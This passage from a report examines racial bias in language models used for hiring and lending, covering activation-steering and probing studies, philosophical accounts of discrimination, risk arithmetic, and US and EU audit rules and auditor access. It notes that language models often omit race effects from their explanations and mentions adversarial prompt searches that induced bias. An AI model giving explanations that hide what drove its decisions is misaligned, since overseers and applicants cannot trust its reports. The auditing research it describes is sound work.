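This is stronger evidence than the mortgage steering that group information can affect decisions, because Karvonen and Marks produced the gaps with plausible prompts, without amplifying anything. The models therefore had a difference that such prompts could trigger. Moving activations to a point between the two groups nearly closed the gaps. Outcome tests were enough to reveal the gaps, and the internal edit helped explain and reduce them.

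The two studies also point to biases in opposite directions. Karvonen and Marks tested the same version of Gemma 3 that Tripathy and Buckmann steered. Realistic hiring prompts led the model to favour Black candidates, whereas steering it in the mortgage task suggested a hidden bias against Black applicants. The tasks differ, so both results could be right. But an auditor who used the mortgage result to predict how Gemma would treat job applicants would have got the direction wrong.

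### Recognising a group without mistreating it

A model sometimes needs information about groups, for example to translate a name correctly. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether they could remove stereotypes from Gemma 2 without damaging its ability to recognise which names people associate with which groups. They asked it to match names to races and genders, which it did well. They also asked it to match occupations to races and genders, where any consistent pattern would be a stereotype. They measured stereotyping by how far its answers for each occupation were from an even split between groups.

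They then switched off the sparse autoencoder features that contributed most when the model matched names to groups. With the race features off, racial stereotyping of occupations fell by 34.2%, and accuracy at recognising the race associated with a name fell by 2.1%. With the gender features off, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose by 0.8%.

Many of the influential features activated on formal or technical language, not on explicit mentions of a group. This may be one reason Tripathy and Buckmann found no racial feature in Gemma 3, because influential features may not look racial to someone reading the text that activates them.

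Other ways of choosing features did much worse. One nearly doubled racial stereotyping, and another cut name recognition by 14.5% with little benefit. A method that worked for race and gender made the model 75.5% more biased in its assumptions about the education each job requires. Shan and Mueller describe stereotyping and recognition as independent, but they also call racial bias deeply entangled with recognition. Their figures are consistent with a partial overlap, since even the best method left about two-thirds of the racial stereotyping in place.

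Hu and colleagues argue that bias depends on how a model uses its representation of race, and that having the representation is not a problem in itself. They gave three open models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned a patient's language or country but not race, and asked the models to infer the patient's race. Llama 3.1 classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers found neurons associated with racial groups and reversed their effect, which corrected about 80% of Llama's answers for the white patients it had classified as Asian.

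The most active neurons did not always have the most influence on the model's answers. In Llama, neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were consistently active, but altering them changed fewer answers than altering neurons linked to explicit racial labels. An auditor who measured only activity would have picked the less influential neurons.

However, the 80% figure overstates the success. The models had only three options, so suppressing the wrong answer left two, one of which was correct. Since the task was to guess a patient's race, the experiment could not show whether the models would treat patients differently because of it. The conclusion is sensible, but the hiring tests support it better, because the same models recognised the same names and treated candidates almost equally under one prompt and unequally under another.

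Reducing a model's awareness of race may make some biases worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 before and after post-training. They asked each model whether it agreed with racial stereotypes, and separately had it pair the words "black" and "white" with words for guilt, weapons and unpleasant things. In the 70-billion-parameter version, post-training cut agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share of pairings that linked "black" with the negative words from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

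Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller version of Llama 3. Before post-training, the model represented "black" and "white" in these word tests as potentially either races or colours. Afterwards, it represented them mainly as colours. The researchers suggest that this is why the model's safeguards did not activate.

To test this, they replaced the model's activations for the two words with activations from a sentence that was clearly about race. The biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to interpret the words as races cut them to 42.4%. Both interventions worked best in the early layers.

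These pairings may not all be racial bias. A model that represents "black" as a colour may link it with a revolver because many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the model represents "black" as a colour. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the larger post-trained model linked the Black-associated names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time. Job and loan applications contain names, so that result is more relevant to them than the pairings of ambiguous words.

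Even so, the experiment shows that reducing the representation of race is not always the right fix. Moving activations to a racial midpoint helped in the hiring tests, where names made race obvious and the models used it. In the word tests, however, bias fell when the researchers made race easier for the model to recognise.

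## When does an internal difference count as harm?

On most accounts of what makes discrimination wrong, information about race inside a model harms nobody until it affects a decision or creates a real chance of doing so. They disagree about some borderline cases, such as a bank that knows its model could start to discriminate and does nothing. Auditors need a view on those cases because measuring activations can show that a difference exists but not that it is a fault.

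### Five versions of one bank

Suppose a bank's model scores mortgage applicants out of 100, and the bank approves everyone who scores at least 60. Ms Reed, who is Black, applies. An identical white applicant would score 62. Here are five ways the model might handle her race:

1. A probe can identify her race from the activations, but the information never affects anyone's score. She scores 62.
2. She scores 62, but would score 55 if an engineer added 40 copies of a race direction to the activations.
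3. She scores 62, but would score 55 if the bank added a paragraph about its company culture to the prompt. The bank has not done so.
4. Because of her race, the model takes 5 points off its rating of her job stability and adds 5 to its rating of her savings. She still scores 62.
5. She scores 55 because of her race, and the bank turns her down.

The first three cases are encoded, steerable and triggerable differences, and the fifth is an operative one. The fourth doesn't fit neatly into any one definition, because race changes the parts of the score but not the total.

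### Four accounts of the wrong

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it makes people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative without it. Hellman (2014), reviewing Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?*, explains that his account gives more weight to the interests of people who are badly off or who deserve more. It can also include harm to third parties and small contributions to a group's wider disadvantage.

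Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, argue that some discrimination is wrong even though it harms nobody. In one example, a firm's staff vote on whether to hire an applicant. One man votes against her because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. In another, a racist admissions officer at Cambridge rejects applicants with dark skin but secures each of them an extra place at Oxford, which they like just as much.

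A defender of the harm account can answer that the voter has a bad character but has done nothing impermissible. Slavny and Parr think this answer has implausible implications if it rests on a general rule that intentions never affect permissibility. Under that rule, if somebody threatens to kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, she acts permissibly even if she robs it for the thrill.

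The voter resembles a model with a hidden bias in that his racist input leaves the result unchanged, but his vote seems wrong because of his reason for casting it. Suppose instead that a faulty voting machine adds one "no" whenever the applicant is Black, and the majority is large enough that the extra vote makes no difference. It is hard to say that anyone has wronged the applicant, though the firm should certainly repair the machine before a closer vote.

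Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that discrimination is wrong when what it expresses demeans people by treating them as less than equal in moral worth. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its history and social context, and on the power of the person who does it, but not on that person's intentions or the act's effects. In an example from her review, some American states gave same-sex couples the same rights as other couples but would not call their unions marriages, and critics objected that the different label marked same-sex couples as inferior.

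Lippert-Rasmussen replied that such a law might express a low opinion of gay couples' unions without implying that gay people matter less. Hellman calls this criticism insightful. *Discrimination*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises another problem. A tourist who doesn't know the language may say a slur by accident. If the slur hurts nobody and the tourist wasn't careless, the word's conventional meaning alone hardly seems enough to make the remark wrong.

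Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests disrespect for people's equality or autonomy. On this view, the wrong lies in how the discriminator treats people in his own thinking. A decision-maker respects someone as an equal by trying to find out what her interests are and giving them the same weight as anyone else's. He can fail to do this without hating anybody. Eidelson's view explains why it seems wrong to fire a woman because of her sex even if she soon finds a better job and never learns the reason. Some philosophers reply that a person's reasons usually affect how much we should blame him, not whether his act was permissible. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known defender of that position, makes an exception for discrimination.

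Moreau argues in *Faces of Inequality* that discrimination wrongs people when it fails to treat them as equals, which can happen in three ways. It can hold a whole group in a lower social position. It can deny someone a good she needs to be a full member of society. Or it can take away what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions about one's life without having to treat a trait such as race as a disadvantage.

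Moreau's example of the third wrong is a Colorado baker who refused to make a wedding cake for two men. Another shop then gave the couple a free cake, but Moreau argues that this did not undo the wrong, because the refusal had already forced them to think about their sexual orientation while planning a wedding. Critics suspect that her second and third wrongs are really forms of the first.

### Can a belief wrong someone by itself?

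Case 1 would be a wrong if merely thinking about a person in a certain way could wrong her. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a racist belief can wrong the person it is about, even if the believer never acts on it. David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that such wrongs exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position in between, which holds that someone with a discriminatory belief is more likely to act on it, so the belief exposes other people to a risk, and that this risk is itself a disadvantage.

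The middle position is the easiest to apply to software, because an auditor can investigate a risk without settling whether a model has beliefs. Case 1 would not be objectionable even on Basu's position, because the model has registered that Ms Reed is Black, which is true and not derogatory. The case would be harder to decide if the activations linked Black applicants with dishonesty, but someone would then have to argue that an association between two directions in a network amounts to a belief about Ms Reed.

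The phrase "representational harm" can make case 1 sound worse than it is. Researchers use the phrase for harm that comes from how a system portrays a group. *Algorithmic Fairness*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney found that searches for first names that sound Black returned arrest-related results 25% more often than searches for first names that sound white. Such results can reinforce a stereotype even if nobody loses a job or a loan.

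Researchers disagree about what counts as representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) treats these harms as effects of what a system does with words, such as stereotyping or demeaning a group. It also separates disputes over what the concept covers from disputes over whether a given test measures it well. Jennifer Chien and David Danks, in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024), argue that definitions should include changes in people's thoughts and feelings as well as their behavior.

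That definition is broad, but it concerns the thoughts and feelings of people who encounter the system. An internal representation that never reaches them through an output has no effect on what they think or feel. If the bank's model also wrote letters to applicants, and its letters to Black applicants repeatedly described them as unreliable, those letters could do representational harm even if approval rates stayed equal. An auditor would find this harm by reading the letters.

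### The verdicts

None of these philosophers has judged the five cases, so the verdicts below are inferences from their accounts. The disrespect column concerns the people who run the bank.

| Case | Harm (Lippert-Rasmussen) | Demeaning treatment (Hellman) | Disrespect (Eidelson) | Unequal treatment (Moreau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encoded, no effect on scores | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Changes decisions only under extreme steering | No | No | No | No |
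| 3. Changes decisions after an ordinary prompt edit | Not yet, but a risk | No | Yes, if the bank knows and gives the risk too little weight | Possibly, if applicants have to plan around it |
| 4. Two effects cancel | No | Only if somebody sees the parts | Only if somebody chose the adjustments | Only if somebody sees the parts |
| 5. Changes decisions now | Yes | Probably | Only if the bank knew or was careless | Yes |

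Steering adds little risk in case 2, because a malicious employee with enough access to steer the model could discriminate more easily by changing the scores directly. The sensitivity that steering exposes would matter if it predicted how the model responds to ordinary prompts, but the bank would then be in case 3.

In case 3, nobody is worse off yet. If the bank never adds the paragraph, Ms Reed gets the same loan she would have got from a model without the flaw. The bank has a reason to act now because of the risk, but Ms Reed has no loss to be compensated for, which is roughly how the Supreme Court treated the unsent credit files in *TransUnion*. Under Moreau's account, she could still be wronged. If applicants learn that lenders' models may react to names, Ms Reed might reasonably wonder whether to apply under her initials, and she would then be having to plan around her race. That burden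 would come from the bank's decision to leave the flaw in place, not from the auditor who published the finding.

How we should judge case 4 depends on where the two adjustments came from. If a developer noticed the penalty for job stability and added a bonus for savings to hide it, the case resembles that of the admissions officer who finds places at Oxford. If training produced both adjustments, it is closer to that of the faulty voting machine. It also matters who sees the stability rating. A loan officer who sees only that rating may come to think of Black applicants as unreliable workers, and an applicant who receives a copy has grounds to feel demeaned.

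Case 4 applies only if the effects cancel for each applicant. If the model took 5 points from Ms Reed and gave 5 to another Black applicant, the group's average would be unchanged, but Ms Reed would be in case 5. Case 4 is also a latent risk, because the bank might drop the savings rating next year, leaving nothing to offset the penalty for job stability.

Case 5 shows why disrespect is a poor sole standard for an audit. A bank that tested its model carefully and missed the problem has not disrespected Ms Reed, but she has still lost a house. The entry in Hellman's column is "Probably" because her account is similarly hard to apply here. It doesn't require intent, and racial exclusion from mortgages has a long and demeaning history in the United States. But the meaning of an act is supposed to be public, and nobody who reads the rejection letter can tell that race was the reason.

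All these verdicts assume that the losing group is already disadvantaged. Many of the 2026 audits found small gaps in favour of Black candidates, and the accounts differ on how to judge those gaps. Lippert-Rasmussen's account gives less weight to harm to better-off people. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that a central purpose of anti-discrimination rules is to break up inequalities that follow lines such as race and gender, because those patterns feed stereotypes and limit later opportunities. A gap in favour of the worse-off group might serve that purpose. A white applicant who lost a loan because of her race would still be worse off and could still complain that the bank had ignored her interests. US statutes protect her on the same terms as Ms Reed.

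### Can a model disrespect anyone?

Eidelson himself writes that predictive algorithms hold "no positive or negative attitudes" toward the people they assess. The philosopher Linda Eggert says machines also lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. If a model has no attitudes and can't weigh anyone's interests, it can't give Ms Reed's interests less weight than other people's.

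This objection is sound as far as the model is concerned. But a model can still discriminate under one common definition, which requires only that a trait explain why someone is worse off. Case 5 meets that definition without any mental state. The definition also covers permissible discrimination, so something else has to make the act wrong, and in case 5 it is the harm. Cases 1 to 4 involve no such harm, and accounts that judge discrimination by the attitudes behind it cannot condemn the model, because it has none.

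The people who build and use the model do have attitudes, and they can be at fault. Moreau argues that someone who unjustifiably disadvantages a group without meaning to may be negligent, because she has not given its members' interests the same weight as her own or other people's. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argue that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group an algorithm scores.

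An auditor could look for evidence of unequal care in how a bank handles comparable flaws. Suppose tests show that one routine prompt edit would lower the scores of Black applicants and another would lower the scores of people with double-barrelled surnames, who are the bank's richest customers. If the bank fixes the second flaw within a week and leaves the first for a year, it has probably given Black applicants' interests less weight. Leaving both unfixed would be a different failing, because the bank would be careless with everybody.

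A bank's ignorance is an excuse only if finding out would have been unreasonably hard. Testing matched pairs is easy, so a bank has little excuse for missing a large gap in its current decisions. Finding case 3 means trying many prompts, and finding case 2 requires access to the model's weights, which a bank that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

Under this way of assigning fault, two banks can run identical models, with identical activations, and only one of them may be doing wrong, because it ignored a warning that the other acted on. A mechanism audit can therefore provide evidence about what a bank should have known, but it cannot establish on its own whether the bank behaved badly.

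### Latent differences as risk

If a latent difference matters because of what it might do, how much it matters should depend on the size and probability of that effect. Suppose 50,000 Black applicants will apply to a bank over the next year, and there is a 2% chance that the bank will adopt a prompt that opens a 5-point gap in approvals for the whole year. Suppose also that everyone denied because of the gap should have been approved.

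0.02 × 0.05 × 50,000 = 50 expected wrongful denials

A second bank has no latent difference, but its model already has a gap of 0.1 percentage points.

1 × 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 expected wrongful denials

On the harm account, the two banks have equally strong reasons to act, other things being equal. Both might pass an ordinary outcome audit. At the first bank, an auditor would find nothing without testing the bad prompt. At the second, if decisions differed in only about 1.5% of matched pairs, as Gemma's did, an auditor would need roughly 115,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

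The calculation also shows the benefit of monitoring results. If the first bank noticed the 5-point gap and restored the old prompt after a tenth of the year's applicants had applied, its expected number of wrongful denials would fall from 50 to 5.

A gap is a net figure, so it can understate the number of people affected. If the bad prompt caused 7% of Black applicants to be denied a loan and 2% to get one they would otherwise have been denied, the gap would still be 5 points, but there would be 3,500 wrongful denials instead of 2,500. The expected number of wrongful denials would be 70.

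An expected value also doesn't show how the harm is spread. The second bank wrongly denies about 50 people every year. The first most likely wrongly denies nobody, but has a 2% chance of wrongly denying 2,500. If 20 banks were in the first bank's position, their expected total would be 1,000 wrongful denials a year, whether or not their failures were linked. If each bank writes its own prompts and the failures are independent, there is about a 33% chance that at least one fails and practically no chance that they all do. If all 20 use one vendor's prompt, there is a 2% chance that they all fail in the same year, wrongly denying 50,000 people.

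Shared failures also make it harder for an applicant to go elsewhere. Suppose three banks have all adopted bad prompts, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of qualified Black applicants. If the banks' errors are independent, one qualified Black applicant in 8,000 is wrongly rejected by all three. If the banks use the same model and make the same errors, one in 20 is. Adding up each bank's expected denials would miss this difference, because the total is the same in both cases. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary errors become a moral concern when they shut a person out of an important opportunity altogether. This can happen even when lenders use different products, if those products were trained on the same data.

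The most serious difficulty is knowing whether the 2% is right. If the true figure were 20%, the first bank could expect 500 wrongful denials, and nobody has a good way to distinguish the two rates in advance. An auditor could write a sample of plausible prompts and count how many open a gap. If none of 100 prompts did, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which allows for up to 75 expected denials. Ruling out anything above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts, and each would need a few hundred matched pairs to reveal a 5-point gap.

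Even a large sample of prompts would be informative only if it resembled the ones banks write. The automated search that turned Gemma against Black-associated names was designed to find the worst prompts, so it doesn't show how often an employee would write one by accident. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests are a better guide because they used ordinary company descriptions. A bank's own record of past prompt edits would be better still. An auditor could rerun old applications through every version of the prompt the bank has used and count how many led the model to treat the groups differently.

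## What do current laws and standards require auditors to test?

None of the main US and EU rules on automated decisions makes inspecting a model's internals a routine part of an audit. New York City requires employers to publish selection rates. Colorado will require notices and human review from January 2027, and from December 2027 the EU will require developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias. The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law against unequal results.

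### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions to have it audited every year. The auditor must have had no part in building, selling or using the software and must have no financial interest in the companies that did. The employer then posts a summary on its website, listing the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

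An employer without enough records of its own can use test data or, in some cases, an audit that pooled several employers' records. The ratio on a company's website may therefore describe other companies' applicants.

The required ratios don't cover age or disability, although city law bars employers from discriminating on either ground. Leaving out disability is a serious gap because disabled applicants are the disadvantaged group that still tends to do worse in the 2026 hiring audits. There is also no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit. The auditor also doesn't have to run matched-pair tests.

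The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) searched 391 employers' websites for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its software isn't covered doesn't have to post anything.

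Enforcement has been weak too. In 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

### What legislators proposed

New York's focus on results was typical of its time. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveys 75 bills on AI and discrimination introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, 62 in the states and 13 in Congress, and sorts their methods into four groups.

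| Method | What it requires | Main weakness, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No AI for certain decisions | Stifles innovation |
| Process | Notice, appeals, human review | Helps individuals but doesn't correct a biased system |
| Inputs | No use of race or its proxies | May protect a system that finds other proxies |
| Outputs | Testing for unequal results | Gives unclear guidance and may be unconstitutional |

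Many bills combined several methods. About 82% of the bills that focused on discrimination regulated outputs, or 94% excluding those that mainly set up commissions or working groups. "Process" in this survey means the procedure around the software. None of the four categories consists of examining how a model computes its answer.

Only a few of the bills that called for a bias audit defined one. A New Jersey bill did, using selection rates and impact ratios much like New York City's. The bills also differed on what should follow a bad result. Some required the company to disclose it, usually to an agency, while others banned the system.

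The chapter interprets the popularity of output rules as a sign that people want the law to correct unequal results, even unintended ones. That is plausible, but the survey includes bills that never passed. Legislators may also have chosen output tests because they are easy to describe in a statute. Colorado has since moved away from output rules.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and complete impact assessments. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and it never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk reports that in April the US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Act. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor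 signed a replacement on 14 May.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and education. It does not require anyone to test for bias. A bank that uses software to help decide on loans must tell applicants that it does. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct factual errors in her data and ask for a human review, which the bank must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

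The statute requires the reviewer to know the principal factors behind the software's output, but nobody has to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets to meet this requirement. The reviewer might therefore learn that the model relied on income and debt, but would have no right to the material needed for a mechanism audit. A list of principal factors is also unlikely to reveal an effect of race, since language models often omit such effects from their explanations.

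Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies. An applicant can sue over a discriminatory decision that software influenced, and a court would divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the tool. Contracts that shift this liability between them are generally void. Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

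The attorney general also has to write detailed rules by 1 January. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses will see the final version only shortly before they must comply. The attorney general's office has answered that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wants that promise in the rules, because a policy statement isn't binding.

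California's civil rights rules for employers, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems, including hiring software, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but in a lawsuit a court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test and to fix what they find. Because the rules don't prescribe a method, an audit of a system's internal mechanisms could count as evidence as easily as a set of impact ratios.

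California's second set of rules, under the state's privacy law, starts on the same day as Colorado's statute. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*. California's rules cover only systems that replace human decision-making, while Colorado's also cover tools that assist it. But California entitles people to more information, including how the system processed their data to produce its output. Businesses must also let people opt out or appeal to a human. An exception covers software that only assesses whether someone can do a job, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer using this exception would be wise to have test results to support it.

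### The EU's duties on data

The EU's AI Act classes most software for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 addresses bias mainly through rules on data. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. For example, a developer who finds that past recruiters hired few women could correct the training examples. The article sets no impact ratio and doesn't mention activations.

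These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. For hiring, credit and similar uses, they now start on 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. For AI in certain products with their own EU safety rules, they start in August 2028.

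The same regulation made it easier to test for bias using sensitive data about real people. An auditor comparing approval rates by ethnicity has to know the applicants' ethnicity, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The 2024 Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to companies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Tests with matched pairs of invented applicants and most of the mechanism audits described earlier don't face this restriction, because they use no real person's data.

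Two provisions of the 2024 Act allow inspection of a model's internals. An outside body that certifies a high-risk system can demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only when all other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. Market regulators can demand source code under similar conditions. Developers of hiring and credit systems certify their own compliance, so only the regulators' power would normally apply to them. It is unclear whether "source code" includes a model's weights.

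### Technical standards

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them, but companies often follow them to show they have been careful. Three standards deal directly with bias.

ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international specification from 2024, covers machine-learning systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. It describes ways to reduce unwanted bias at each stage of a system's life, from collecting the data to adjusting the system's outputs. Some of these methods change how a model learns, for example by penalising unequal error rates during training. A developer can still judge from the results alone whether such methods worked.

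IEEE 7003-2024, from the international engineers' association, focuses more on management. An organisation identifies who might be affected, checks whether its data represent them, assesses the risks, and monitors for changes after launch. It records all this in a "bias profile", which could include internal measurements and would be a natural place to note a triggerable difference that the organisation had found but not yet fixed.

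The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, matters most for the AI Act. It deals with concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. If the European Commission formally adopts it as a reference, developers who follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

None of the three appears to require inspecting activations for compliance. An auditor who added such an inspection would have to choose the method, controls and pass mark without guidance from them.

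### The federal turn against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing laws against policies with unintended discriminatory effects. Several agencies then changed their own rules. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that its civil rights regulations would prohibit only intentional discrimination, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. The Education Department followed in July with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar final rule issued by the Health Department.

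How much these changes matter depends on where the ban on disparate impact came from in the first place.

| Law | Source of the disparate impact rule | Federal action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | The statute, since 1991 | The EEOC has proposed withdrawing its 1978 guidelines | Workers can still sue |
| Title VI (schools, hospitals and others that receive federal money) | Agencies' regulations | The Education and Health departments have removed it | The ban on intentional discrimination |
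| Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court's reading of the statute | Agencies are under orders not to enforce it | Tenants and buyers can still sue |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed | The CFPB has declared that the Act doesn't cover it | Depends on the pending court challenge |

Under Title VI, the agencies have ended both the rule and their enforcement of it. Individuals already could not enforce it, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that only the government could. Under Title VII, the agencies can stop bringing cases and withdraw their advice, but only Congress can repeal the statute and only the courts can strike it down.

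The loss of federal enforcement still matters in practice. A rejected applicant rarely knows how an employer's software treated everyone else, but the EEOC can investigate. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the agency also wants to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of employers report their workforce demographics each year. Those reports can't be used to calculate an impact ratio because they count employees rather than applicants, but they can suggest where to investigate.

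The Trump administration's main argument against disparate-impact theory, shared by other critics, is that fear of lawsuits stops businesses from deciding on merit. The Education Department similarly argued that schools had resorted to racial balancing because they feared federal enforcement. Trump and other critics also contend that the theory wrongly presumes discrimination wherever groups have different results.

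In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, made a constitutional argument against employment disparate impact rules. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) quotes the office's conclusion that disparate impact law "proscribes only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". This reading would make claims much harder to win. An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well.

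Sixty civil rights and education groups replied to the Education Department that discrimination is not always explicit, and that courts have recognised the disparate impact standard for decades. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that an unnecessary barrier that excludes people by race has much the same effect as excluding them openly. A rule that depends on finding a motive is also of little use to people rejected by software, which, as Burrows points out, can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

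The claim that the law presumes discrimination is weak, at least for employment, because an employer can defend a practice with unequal results by showing that the job requires it. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a cautious employer may even out its results rather than pay for a validation study and a trial. But the office's remedy is hard to reconcile with Title VII's requirement of "business necessity", since a practice can be convenient without being necessary. Courts don't have to follow the office's opinion.

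### Does the turn make internal evidence more valuable?

If unequal results alone no longer lead to liability, evidence of unequal treatment becomes more important. An auditor can usually get that evidence by testing matched pairs, without examining the model's internals, and a court can easily understand such a test.

Internal evidence could help workers meet two of the office's demands. A worker could prove what caused a disparity by tracing it to a particular input, such as the name of a college. The worker could also offer an edited version of the same model as the equally good alternative. Karvonen and Marks's edit, which nearly closed the gaps in their hiring tests, is a possible example, but a court would also want to know how well the edited version picked good employees.

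Internal evidence is much less useful for proving intent, because a difference in activations doesn't show what the employer wanted. An audit report that the employer had received could prove that it knew about the difference, but under *Feeney*, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Companies also have a perverse incentive not to look inside their models, because a claimant could obtain the resulting report.

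Evidence of disparate treatment can support a discrimination claim by a person of any race or sex. Most of the racial or sex gaps found in the 2026 hiring audits favoured Black candidates or women, so white and male applicants may be among the first to use such evidence.

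## How could audits of internal mechanisms be standardised?

Two auditors can examine the same model's activations and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, because no standard specifies what to measure or how large an effect is acceptable. Many auditors can't examine activations at all, because the company that owns the model won't give them access to its weights.

### Who can look inside?

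*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. With only that access, an auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't test enough inputs to rule faults out. Access to the weights lets an auditor use gradients to search for damaging inputs more efficiently, fine-tune the model to look for dormant behaviour, and examine its activations. The paper also recommends giving auditors the training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. A fairness auditor might learn, for example, that the people who rated the model's answers during training were unrepresentative.

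One example is a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the chatbot could hardly be tailoring its answers that way. The same reasoning applies to race, but auditors will rarely be able to use it because language models encode differences between names, which can signal race.

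In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, and that any further access should depend on the evidence the audit requires. Query results are unambiguously about the system's behaviour. The same test also works on any model, so regulators can standardise it and keep using it when a developer changes its training methods. A steering test is harder to transfer between models, because layer 24 of Gemma has no exact equivalent in a model with a different design. Query access seems the right starting point for fairness audits. It lets auditors find operative and triggerable differences, and they need access to the activations to find encoded and steerable ones.

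Developers worry that giving auditors a model's weights could lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest research interfaces that run an auditor's code on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor writes tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. This still needs care because some internal measurements would let an outsider reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site, using more than 300 inspectors.

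Access has improved only a little since then. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models still often get only query access, for days rather than weeks. Two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so the researchers propose three levels, from queries alone to full access. They focus on dangerous capabilities, but fairness auditors face the same obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that access to models' internals is highly limited and that access in general depends on the developer's discretion.

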